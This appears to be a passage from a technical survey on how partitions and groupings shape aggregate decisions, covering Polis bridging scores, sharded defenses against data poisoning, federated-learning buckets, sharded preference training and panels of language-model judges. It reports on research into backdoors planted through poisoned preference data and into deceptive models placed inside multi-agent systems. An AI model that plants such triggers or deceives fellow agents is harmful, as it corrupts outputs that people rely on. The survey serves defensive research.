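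Conveners also decide whom to invite. Huang and colleagues sought a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, but admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read about it. In pilots without this filter, many participants were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The filter may have excluded a group with its own view of chatbots, and the score is calculated only from the votes of people who take part.

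The groups depend on how long participants stay and what they write. Across Gelauff's conversations, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only about 8.5% are known to have returned for another. The seven-vote minimum can therefore exclude many people from the clustering, though Polis exempts those who vote on every available statement. Polis also automatically records an agree vote for anyone who submits a statement. Gelauff predicted from submitters' other votes that about 18% would have disagreed with their own statement, counting only cases where a prediction was possible.

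The order in which Polis shows statements partly determines which votes it collects. The software normally gives priority to statements that are new, attract agreement or help to separate participants on the map. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, if the two separate participants equally well. A software error removed these priorities between March 2025 and July 2026.

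### Tests of the rankings

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) applied the Polis method to surveys in which voters in two French presidential elections could approve of as many candidates as they liked. In 2007, 47% of the 2,836 voters surveyed approved of François Bayrou, a centrist. The Polis score ranked him 11th of the 12 candidates, while two scores that Blair and colleagues propose both ranked him first.

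They attribute the low rank to the particular clustering. But their own scores differ from the Polis score in formula as well as in grouping, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the groups. In the 2002 data, the Polis score and one of the new scores both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first.

They also hid some of the votes and compared the resulting rankings with those from the complete data. The Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half of the votes were visible. When they imitated how Polis selects statements, the ranking tended to run opposite to the complete one if few votes were visible. Real conversations usually collect a similarly low share of the possible votes. The median Polis dataset in a public archive contains 15.5% of them, and the Anthropic project collected at most 14% for its 275 statements.

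The comparison probably exaggerates the danger for the Anthropic project. When only 15% of the votes on 12 candidates are visible, each voter has about two votes left, and the Polis method drops people with fewer than seven. Anthropic's participants cast more than 30 votes each on average, so the software had much more information for placing them on the map.

### Alternatives to a single partition

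A score that protects small groups can also favor a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support. Blair and colleagues give the example of 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, with 60 supporters overall. If 42 supporters are in the larger group and 18 in the smaller, support is 60% in each group and the score is 0.36. If 30 supporters are in each group, the score rises to 0.43, although 40 of the 70 in the larger group don't support the statement. Scoring by the lower of the two groups' support rates would reverse the order, with 0.60 for the first case and 0.43 for the second.

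Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, raise the related objection that a statement can rank higher with less overall support. A statement that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support beats one that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support under both the product and the minimum, even though fewer people support it if the parties are equal in size. This can mislead anyone who presents the top-ranked statement as what the public wants. The Anthropic project was much less exposed to this problem, because a score of 0.723 requires at least 72% agreement in every group.

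One alternative to clustering is to fix the groups beforehand. On Remesh, another deliberation platform, organizers typically specify the groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project, and score each statement by its lowest approval rate across them. The choice of statements then can't move people between groups, and the organizers can publish the list of groups before voting starts. But someone still has to choose the groups, and may miss a division that only the votes would reveal.

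Blair and colleagues propose averaging over many partitions instead. Each statement in the conversation defines one partition, with the people who approve of it in one group and everyone else in the other. Their method scores a statement on every partition and takes the mean. They prove that a score must have this form if it ignores voters' identities, doesn't change when every voter is duplicated, and, for a combined set of statements, equals the average of its values for the parts, weighted by their size.

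One version, called *pairwise disagreement*, scores a statement by adding up how often each pair of its supporters disagrees about other statements. A statement scores well if it has many supporters who otherwise vote differently from each other. For a partition with a share *w* of the voters in the first group, and approval rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, the score is 4*w*(1 − *w*)*a*₁*a*₂. This is the Polis product adjusted for group sizes, so a partition that separates a handful of people from everyone else gets little weight.

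Averaging makes the convener's choice of statements matter less. In the example with privacy and humor, clustering into two groups puts T first once most of the statements are about privacy. Under pairwise disagreement, leaving aside the partitions that S and T define, T leads only if more than 80% of the statements are about privacy. A convener can still reach that point by adding enough statements about privacy. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs statements that reflect the population's real divisions. They suggest having human moderators or a language model rate the statements, then giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements.

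## Training data and clients divided into shards

Polis forms its groups from the votes, but engineers who divide training data usually prefer a rule that ignores how an item will affect the result. A developer who collects millions of images or comparisons can't check each one, but can limit the damage from a bad item by keeping it inside one shard. Separate models can also be used to check each other, because they tend to disagree where data are scarce. In federated learning, separate clients already hold the data, and engineers may group the clients so that a few faulty or dishonest ones can't spoil the shared model.

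### The guarantee from a vote between shards

In Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi use a hash function to assign training items to shards, and the shards' classifiers vote on the label. Each inserted or removed item can switch at most one vote and so narrow the lead by at most two. If *n*₁ shards vote for the leading label and *n*₂ for the runner-up, the lead after *r* such changes is still at least

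*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*r*.

If 50 shards vote 30 to 20, switching five votes makes a tie and switching six changes the result. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the lower-numbered label, so five switches are enough if the runner-up has the lower number.

The guarantee is weaker for altered items because the hash may send an item's new version to a different shard from the old one. Each alteration can then affect two shards, so three altered items could switch six votes and overturn the 30–20 result.

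For attacks that change only labels, Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by assigning images to shards without using the labels. They sort the images and deal them out to the shards in turn, which also keeps the shards equal in size. This wouldn't be safe against inserted images, because one new image near the start of the list would shift all the later ones into different shards.

More shards allow a larger lead but leave each classifier with less training data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), color photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which the method still guaranteed a correct label for half the test images.

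| Data | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

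The choice of how many shards to use affects results. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 14.5 percentage points between 50 and 250 shards, so at least 14.5% of the test images received a different label. Most of the drop probably comes from training on less data, and the change increased errors rather than favoring any particular label.

### What a hash protects against

Six harmful items can switch six votes if each enters a different shard, but only one if they all enter the same shard. Random assignment comes close to the worse case. With 50 shards, it puts the six items in six different shards 73% of the time.

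An attacker who knows the hash may be able to choose which shard a new image goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of shards, so a tiny change in brightness can move a new image to another shard. The guarantee already accounts for this because it assumes the worst placement.

The proof doesn't account for a chair who picks the hash to suit a result, because it compares the original and altered training data under the same hash. A different hash might produce a different label from the same clean data, and that label would have its own guarantee.

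Many hash functions take a seed, an extra number that changes all the assignments. If a seed divided the nine raters from the first example into three random groups of three, B would win with about 21% of seeds. A chair who could try ten seeds and announce only one would have about a 91% chance of finding one that makes B win. Fixing the seed before anyone knows the votes prevents this search.

Trying different random seeds works much less well when shards are large and the majority is clear. Suppose 20 shards hold 100 comparisons each, 35% of all the comparisons favor B, and each shard votes with its majority. A chair who could assign comparisons freely could give B 51 of the 100 in each of 13 shards, so B would win 13–7. With random assignment, fewer than one shard in a thousand would have a majority for B, and no realistic number of seeds would give B eleven shards. If 49% of the comparisons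 favored B, many shards could have a majority for either side, and trying a modest number of seeds might be enough to find one that makes B win.

### Overlapping shards

Putting each item in several training sets can reduce the harm a poisoned item does. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the data into many small parts and combine copies of them into larger, overlapping sets. They train one classifier on each set and combine the predictions by vote.

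Suppose there are 500 classifiers and each training item goes to ten of them. Each classifier still trains on about a fiftieth of the data, as it would with 50 separate shards. If the vote is 300 to 200, an item that switches ten votes from the leader to the runner-up narrows the lead by 20, so five such items could erase it. But if four of the ten classifiers trained on an item already vote for the runner-up, the item can switch only the other six and narrow the lead by 12. If this were true of every item, eight harmful items would still leave the leader four votes ahead.

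Real votes don't divide so evenly. Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct label by at most 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, without changing accuracy on clean data. In the example, it also requires training ten times as many classifiers. The chair must still decide how to divide the data and which parts to combine.

### Buckets of clients

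In federated learning, if the server averages the clients' updates, one client can distort the result by sending an extreme update. Engineers therefore replace the average with a robust rule, such as the median of each model parameter or Krum, which selects the single update closest to its neighbors.

Robust rules can also exclude honest clients whose data are unusual. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which nearly equal numbers of clients send 1 and −1. The mean is close to 0, but the median is either 1 or −1, which leaves out almost half the clients.

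Their remedy is to put the clients into small random *buckets*, average the updates within each bucket and apply the robust rule to the averages. The averages vary less than the original updates do. But one faulty client can spoil its bucket's average, so the share of bad inputs may grow in proportion to the bucket size.

Suppose 20 clients include four faulty ones, and the server randomly divides them into four buckets of five. Each faulty client can spoil the bucket it lands in. The four would land in a single bucket 0.4% of the time, two buckets 25% of the time, three 62% of the time and all four 13% of the time. A median of the buckets is safe only if more than half of them are good, so it would not be safe in 99.6% of draws. With ten buckets of two, the faulty clients can spoil at most four, which always leaves at least six good buckets, enough for the median to be safe.

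Karimireddy and colleagues set the bucket size by dividing the share of faulty inputs the rule can tolerate by the share of faulty clients, and rounding down. A median tolerates just under half, so if 20% of clients are faulty, the bucket size is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which rounds down to two. Their guarantee for Krum requires a faulty share below one quarter, so the bucket size is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, which rounds down to one, meaning no grouping.

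They tested buckets of two on MNIST, with different digits on different clients. In one experiment all the clients were honest, but some digits were much rarer than others. In a second, five of 25 clients were dishonest and copied the update of one honest client, which gave that client's data extra influence. The table shows test accuracy.

| Rule | All honest, no buckets | All honest, buckets of two | Five copying, no buckets | Five copying, buckets of two |
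|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Bucketing made almost no difference to the plain average, as expected when groups are about equal in size. It helped all three robust rules, including Krum, even though buckets of two are larger than Krum's guarantee allows when a fifth of the clients are faulty. The plain average did best in both experiments because a copied update isn't extreme. It wouldn't have this advantage if a client sent arbitrary values.

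Later tests show that buckets can fail to help under harsher conditions. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. Under one combined attack on MNIST, the accuracy of the geometric median with buckets fell by more than 31% as the clients' data became less alike. Training with another rule, which limits the size of each update, did not converge on a working model with or without buckets. When 40% of clients are malicious, the formula for the maximum bucket size with a median gives 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so even buckets of two would be too large.

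The server draws new buckets at every training step, so a chair who wanted to steer the model would have to influence the draw repeatedly. Even if the draw is fair, the server can't tell an honest client with rare data from a malicious one. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this ambiguity causes an error that no algorithm can remove and that grows with the share of faulty clients and the differences between honest clients' data. They also show that the error can vanish if the model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once.

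### Groups fixed by user ID

A guarantee against a limited number of altered training items is little help in federated learning, because one malicious client can alter all of its own data. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead guarantees against a limited number of malicious clients. The server assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote on the label for a new input. Clients can't change their IDs after registration, so a malicious client can't move to another group.

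In a test on MNIST, 1,000 clients formed 500 groups. If 100 clients are malicious, they can reach at most 100 groups and narrow the top label's lead by at most 200 votes. For 81% of the test images, the correct label led by enough to win whatever the malicious clients sent. An attacker who registers many fake clients can reach more groups, and the guarantee counts each fake client separately. The guarantee also doesn't cover a server that assigns IDs or picks a hash to influence the result.

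Bucketing combines the average update from each bucket into one shared model, whereas each group in FLCert has its own model, which votes for a label. Each vote counts the same regardless of the model's confidence. FLCert also keeps the same groups throughout training, so a chair chooses one partition instead of a new one at each step.

A second version of FLCert samples clients at random, so groups can overlap. When there are only a few clients, the server can train a model for every possible group of a given size. Five clients, for example, can form ten different groups of three. The chair can then choose only the group size, because every group of that size is used.

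Applying this to the nine raters would restore the pooled majority. A has a majority in 50 of the 84 possible groups of three and B in 34, so A wins. But 1,000 clients form about 166 million groups of three, and a server can train models for only a sample of them. The security guarantee then has a small chance of being wrong, and a chair who controls the sampling regains some influence.

### The order of training batches

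Most neural networks learn from data in small batches and adjust their parameters after each one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) found in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that changing the order and composition of the batches can change what a model learns, even if the data itself stays the same.

Reordering whole batches of training data lowered an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, and rearranging individual items lowered it to between 26% and 31%. On a news classification task, reordering whole batches changed accuracy by less than one point, while rearranging items lowered it by 2 to 34 points. In other experiments, batches of selected ordinary items trained the model to give a particular answer whenever a trigger appeared.

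This influence differs from control by partition. Shards produce separate results, and counting their votes in another order doesn't change the total. Batches update one model in turn, so each update starts from the parameters left by earlier batches. If all batches were the same size and every update were calculated from the same starting model, the updates would add up to the same total in any order or grouping. Shumailov and colleagues show that the order-dependent part is a correction, which grows with the square of the step size when steps are small. Batches also have no majorities to win, so packing and cracking don't apply.

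Levine and Feizi remove the effect of order within each shard by sorting the items before training and fixing the random seed, so the trained classifier depends only on which items are in its shard. They use a different seed for each shard to make the classifiers' errors less alike. The protection against order effects works only if the training software follows this procedure, and Shumailov and colleagues point out that developers rarely test whether data arrive in the order they expect.

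### Human feedback in shards

Researchers have also begun to divide the human comparisons used to train language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split a public set of comparisons, which judge answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, into 20 shards. They trained a language model on each shard by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The 20 models write an answer together by voting on one token at a time and adding each winner to the text.

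The table shows how often the first token was guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker changed a given number of training items. The ranges cover three small models. The run-off version adds a second vote between the leading tokens.

| Items changed | Plain vote | With a run-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% | 100% |
| 3 | 66–83% | 99–100% |
| 5 | 45–70% | 91–96% |
| 7 | 27–59% | 73–85% |
| 9 | 10–46% | 42–62% |

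For a plain vote to withstand nine changes, at least 19 of the 20 models must agree. Longer text is harder to protect, because one changed token can alter everything after it. With one changed item, the plain vote guaranteed about six tokens on average, and the run-off about eight.

Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many changes an attacker would need to produce a particular harmful answer. Forcing a particular answer is equivalent to constructive control, and changing the answer to anything else is equivalent to destructive control. If the 20 models vote 12–8 between two tokens, switching three votes puts the runner-up ahead. An attacker would need to switch eight votes to elect a third token that starts with none, which could leave the other two with six each, because seven would only tie it with one of them.

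They then tested an attack that altered about 10% of the comparisons so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject. Dividing the data reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 cases. Where the single model was most vulnerable, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. The voting guarantee can't explain this, because that many altered comparisons could reach every shard. Each shard's model also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so some of the improvement may come from learning less overall, including less of the attack.

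Voting takes a lot of computation when every model has to run. In another test, 500 models chose which software tool an AI agent should use. Half the test cases could withstand at least 248 changes to the 50,000 training examples. However, running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but would not reduce the computation.

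Taking the minimum across shards gives a single shard more power than a vote does. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train models on separate parts of the preference data and favor responses that all of the models consider likely. They aim to stop a model from exploiting errors in what it has learned about people's preferences. Two or three shards worked best, and on two of the models they tested, adding more made the answers worse because each shard had less data.

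In a simplified version of this method, suppose four models all give response X a probability of 0.5 and response Z a probability of 0.3. X has the higher minimum. If the chair moves most of the comparisons unfavorable to X into one shard, that shard's model might give X 0.2 while the other three give it 0.6. X's average is still 0.5, but its minimum is now below Z's. Barla and colleagues' proof assumes that repeated comparisons are spread evenly across the shards, which rules out this kind of concentration.

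Neither study tested whether a chair could steer a model by choosing the shards, and Ghitu and Wicker don't explain how they assigned comparisons to shards. Any claim about what a chair could achieve is therefore an inference from the design. The earlier calculation, in which 35% of comparisons are enough to win 13 of 20 shards, assumes that each shard's model follows a bare majority of its data. Real models may respond more gradually, or to much smaller amounts of data.

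Tests suggest that ordinary reward models respond gradually to corrupted preference data. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in about 16% of comparisons halved the average gap between a small model's scores for the two answers. For a larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. But *SAFER* (2025) cites research in which a deliberate attack planted a hidden harmful behavior by poisoning only 0.5% of the preference data.

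These results suggest opposite strategies for a hostile chair. If 0.5% of the comparisons are harmful, they make up 0.5% of each shard when the chair spreads them evenly over 20 shards, or 10% of a single shard when the chair puts them all there. Spreading them would affect more votes if a very small share is enough to change a model, but changing preferences broadly would require enough harmful comparisons in each target shard to outweigh the rest.

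Assigning feedback by rater, as FLCert does with clients, would confine a dishonest rater to one shard. But with only a few raters per shard, a minority of raters could control most of the shards. If 60 raters were split into 20 shards of three, for example, 22 raters placed two to a shard would hold a majority in 11 shards, and they would control those shards if every rater supplied the same amount of feedback and each model followed the majority of its raters. Assigning individual comparisons at random would make this outcome much less likely, but it would let one prolific dishonest rater's feedback into every shard.

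## Committees of models that vote in stages

Deep Partition Aggregation trains each classifier on its own shard of the data. A committee of already trained language models lacks this separation, because its members have often been trained on similar text and several may come from the same company.

Suppose nine models judge two responses, A and B. Five belong to one model family and prefer A. Two belong to a second family and two to a third, and these four prefer B. A wins a pooled vote 5–4. If each family votes first and its majority counts as one vote, B wins 2–1. The chair can get this partition from the models' names without searching for it, and can reasonably justify it on the grounds that models from one family may make the same mistakes.

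### How committees reach an answer

Most committees of models don't vote in stages. Zhao, Wang and Peng surveyed 52 multi-agent systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality voting.

Panels of model judges usually pool their votes. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of nine models, three from OpenAI and one from each of six other companies. It consults the models it expects to be most reliable first and stops once the remaining votes can't change the winner, which takes about six models on average. If each company's models first voted among themselves and the company then cast a single vote, OpenAI's share of the vote would fall from a third to a seventh, and four models from four other companies could outvote the remaining five.

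*Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses exactly this kind of family-first voting, which is a group-vote rule, for models that process both images and text.

The best-known design with nested groups of agents counts all the agents' votes in a single pool, so it isn't a group-vote rule, although it looks like one. *On the Discussion of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts agents into groups of three. Each agent reads the answers and explanations of its own group, but only the answers of the other groups. After the discussion, all the agents vote, and only a tie leads to another stage, in which either a "secretary" model decides or one representative from each group joins a further discussion and vote. The original algorithm sets the groups for every level before the discussion starts, so a representative may disagree with most of its group, although *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent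 Debate For Problem-Solving* describes the representatives as carrying forward their groups' majority answers.

Other designs let the agents choose among answers they wrote themselves. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), the agents discuss a problem for three rounds, each writes a solution, and all of them vote, for example by ranking the solutions or distributing up to 25 points among them. This works like a run-off rule in which every agent is a group of one, so there is no partition for a chair to exploit. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) adds a step after the vote. The agent whose answer won reads all the other answers and the reasons for the votes, then writes the final response, which may differ from the winning answer.

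Layered systems, known as *mixtures of agents*, often have no vote. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested one with seven models. Three models answer the question, three more read those answers and write new ones, and a final model reads the new answers and writes the response. The final model may follow the majority of those answers but isn't required to.

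| Design | What decides the result | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge panel | One vote per model | Pooled |
| Family-first panel | One vote per family | Group-vote |
| Nested discussion groups | One vote per agent, with representatives or a secretary after a tie | Pooled, with a tie-break |
| Vote on the agents' own solutions | One ballot per agent | Run-off with groups of one |
| Vote, then rewrite | The winning agent's final text | Pooled vote followed by synthesis |
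| Mixture of agents | The last model's text | Synthesis with no explicit vote |

### One vote per judge or one per family

Giving each judge equal weight avoids the need to define a family. It is also the more accurate rule if the judges err independently and are equally reliable, as the jury theorem implies. But whoever assembles the panel can favor one side by adding more judges from a family that supports it. In the example, a panel with one judge from each family would choose B by 2–1. A wins in the larger panel only because that panel has five judges from the first family.

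Family-first voting removes that advantage, because a family has one vote however many judges it has. But the chair can influence the result by deciding what counts as a family. If the chair treats the five judges who prefer A as three separate generations of models, A wins 3–2. If the chair merges the two families that prefer B, on the grounds that they make similar mistakes, the result is a 1–1 tie. The individual judges' votes are the same in both cases, and each definition of a family could sound reasonable.

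*Hidden Clones* gives three conditions under which family-first voting should be more accurate than pooled voting. The families must differ in size, each family's majority must be right more than half the time, and the gain from discounting shared errors must exceed the loss from ignoring margins within families. When families are the same size, pooled voting already gives each the same weight, so the benefit disappears. The two methods can still disagree, as they did for the nine raters in three groups of three.

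### How nine judges can amount to two votes

The case for a discount depends on how often judges are wrong on the same items. Kohli had nine judges decide, for each of 1,000 items, whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority label from 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items, averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs of judges.

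A formula from survey sampling, due to Leslie Kish, turns this average *r* into an *effective number of votes* for *k* judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The formula gives nine votes when the judges' errors are unrelated and one when their errors are identical. As the number of judges grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, or about 2.6, so no number of similar judges would be worth three independent ones. Five judges already provide nearly two effective votes.

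The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On three other sets of questions, the effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5, and the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number on the original items to 1.94.

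Human annotators often disagreed about these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But this can't explain most of the effect, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

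A panel can sometimes beat its best member. On five tests of math, science and general knowledge, the nine-model vote in Liu and colleagues averaged 87.0%, compared with 84.8% for the top single model, and was ahead on all five. Part of that gain comes from asking more than once, since sampling nine answers from a single model and taking the most common one scored 85.8%. Correlated errors reduce what a panel can add, and whether any gain remains depends on how far the best member is ahead of the others.

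### How large a discount a family deserves

In Kohli, judges from different families shared errors almost as much as judges from the same family, with average correlations of 0.389 and 0.436, so grouping by family is not an obvious remedy. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

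These figures give a rough idea of how much to discount the family of five in the example. Correlation that all the judges share is no reason to discount one family more than another. The relevant quantity is the extra correlation within families, as a share of the most it could be:

*c* = (0.436 − 0.389) / (1 − 0.389) ≈ 0.08.

We can then apply Kish's formula to each family separately, with *c* in place of *r*. The five judges are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.08), or about 3.8 votes, and the two pairs are worth about 3.7 together, so A wins. On RewardBench, a test in which the same nine judges choose between two responses, the gap between same-family and cross-family correlation was larger, and *c* comes to about 0.19. The five are then worth about 2.8 votes and the two pairs about 3.4 together, so B wins. The winner changes from A to B when *c* rises above 1/11.

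These weights keep the weighted average of the votes as stable as possible if all the judges are equally accurate and their correlations depend only on family. The calculation is an inference from the published correlations, and no one has tested it on a panel of this shape.

One vote per family is a much heavier discount. Its overall accuracy is a separate question from who should win a particular 5–4 vote. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. With probability *c*, all the judges in a family give the same shared answer, and otherwise they answer independently. The families don't affect each other, and a coin toss settles ties within a pair. The table shows how often each rule would be right for families of five, two and two.

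| Extra correlation within families (*c*) | Pooled vote | Family-first vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 84.2% |
| 0.08 | 88.1% | 83.7% |
| 0.19 | 85.5% | 83.1% |
| 0.34 | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 78.4% |

If all nine judges sometimes gave one shared answer, both figures would move towards 70%, but the same rule would stay ahead, because both rules give the same result when the judges are unanimous. In this model, family-first voting is worth using only if *c* is above about a third, well above both estimates. It mostly goes wrong when a family is divided, because it then treats a 3–2 majority among five judges as unanimous. A partial discount is therefore easier to defend than one vote per family, at least for judges like these.

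More elaborate weights have helped little in practice. In Kohli, weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score on the original items by 0.2 points. Weights based on all pairwise correlations helped on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset.

A committee could also compare arguments instead of counting votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, find the step at which the agents' reasoning first diverges and ask another model which branch has better support. This improved accuracy over majority voting by about three percentage points on average. When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, a case in which majority voting always fails, the method found the right answer 65% of the time on one set of math problems and 82% on another. The agents were small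 models with at most eight billion parameters. Because the auditing model makes the final decision, the designer's choice of auditor now matters more than the choice of groups.

### Judges who favor their own family

Judges from the same model family may share preferences as well as mistakes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families make 9,312 comparisons of answers written by models from the same four families. No judge assessed its own answers.

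A judge may often support its own family's answers because they are good, so the study measured how much more support each family's answers received from their own family's judge than from the other three judges. The difference was 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Judges also assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that judges prefer the text because it is more predictable to them.

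When one judge on a panel shared a model family with one of the candidates, the outcome differed from that of a family-balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of these differences may reflect unstable judging, because reversing the order of the two answers changed a judge's choice 55.4% of the time. The study scored those cases as ties.

Awuni and colleagues obtained the 18.5% figure by changing which judges took part, not by dividing a fixed panel into different groups, so it doesn't measure how much partition control could achieve. The result does show that a designer could favor a model by choosing its relatives as judges, and the researchers acknowledge this risk.

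Family-first voting would reduce this favoritism but not remove it. Suppose A and B are equally good and A's author belongs to the family of five. Unrelated judges choose A half the time, and the five judges in that family choose it 56.7% of the time, based on the average difference in the study. If all nine judge independently, A wins 59% of the time when their votes are pooled and 56% of the time under family-first voting.

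### Layered systems with a deceptive member

In a mixture of agents, a single model can influence the result far more than its share of the votes would suggest. Wolf and colleagues measured how often a system's answers beat those of an earlier GPT-4 model, after adjusting for length. The final model won 38.1% of comparisons on its own and 49.2% as part of a seven-model system. When the researchers instructed one of the other six models to argue for wrong conclusions, the system's win rate fell to 37.9%, erasing the gain.

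The damage was greater on a reading test in which the final model couldn't see the passage and each of the others saw only part of it. One deceptive model cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. In a different setup, where the other models could all read the whole passage, accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 87.8%. A model that alone holds part of the evidence is hard to contradict, so dividing information among the models gives each one more influence over the answer.

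A model's position also matters, unlike in a pooled vote, where rearranging the judges changes nothing. In one set of tests, three of the six supporting models were deceptive, and accuracy ranged from 23% to 64% when the researchers changed only those models' positions. Deceptive models closer to the final model weren't always more effective, because they produced weaker arguments after reading truthful answers. When they ignored those answers, being closer did make them more effective.

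This is the closest layered systems come to control by partition. Whoever arranges the layers can change the result without replacing a model, but only by changing what the models read and write. The system never counts votes, so the arithmetic of packing and cracking doesn't apply. The tests used models instructed to deceive, so they don't show how much the layout matters when every model is honest but some are mistaken.

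Wolf and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy with defenses that restore a form of majority rule. One defense runs the final model on different subsets of the answers and takes a vote of the results, which raised accuracy on the reading test from 44% to 61%. The improvement may have been limited because, with three answers, a deceptive one appears in four of the seven non-empty subsets. Another defense sorts the answers into two clusters by similarity and discards the smaller one, which raised accuracy to 82%. But it would also discard a lone correct answer, the kind that reasoning audits are meant to save.

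### The same models in different groups

An experiment would have to keep the models and their votes fixed and change only the groups to isolate the effect of a partition. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this across a range of partitions. *Hidden Clones* comes closest by comparing a pooled vote with a family-first vote over the same models, but this compares only one partition with no partition. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) describes teams of equals and teams in which a leader instructs the others. These teams differ in who has authority, not in whose votes are combined.

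*Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had six copies of GPT-3.5 discuss 460 logic problems, either as one group that shared all its explanations or in equal groups that shared explanations only among their own members. Both versions ended with a pooled decision. The table shows accuracy with five prompts.

| Information in the prompt | One group | Separate groups |
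|---|---|---|
| Question only | 69.1% | 73.3% |
| Description of the task | 76.3% | 74.1% |
| Answer format | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| Description and format | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Description, format and a worked example | 74.8% | 77.4% |

Separate groups scored one to four points higher with four of the five prompts and two points lower with the fifth. These differences are small for a set of 460 problems, and the grouped version also had a secretary to break ties. If the effect is real, it comes from the discussion, because the final count ignored the groups.

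In *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026) varied the number of groups in a simulated population of about 10,000 individuals, who each saw one factor relevant to a yes-or-no prediction. When a weighted sum of the factors determined the answer, a single group predicted best. When the answer flipped each time a factor crossed a threshold, a single group did no better than chance and an intermediate number of groups did best. A group-vote rule can represent some patterns that a pooled sum can't. But the individuals learned by imitating others in their own group, so changing the groups also changed their opinions.

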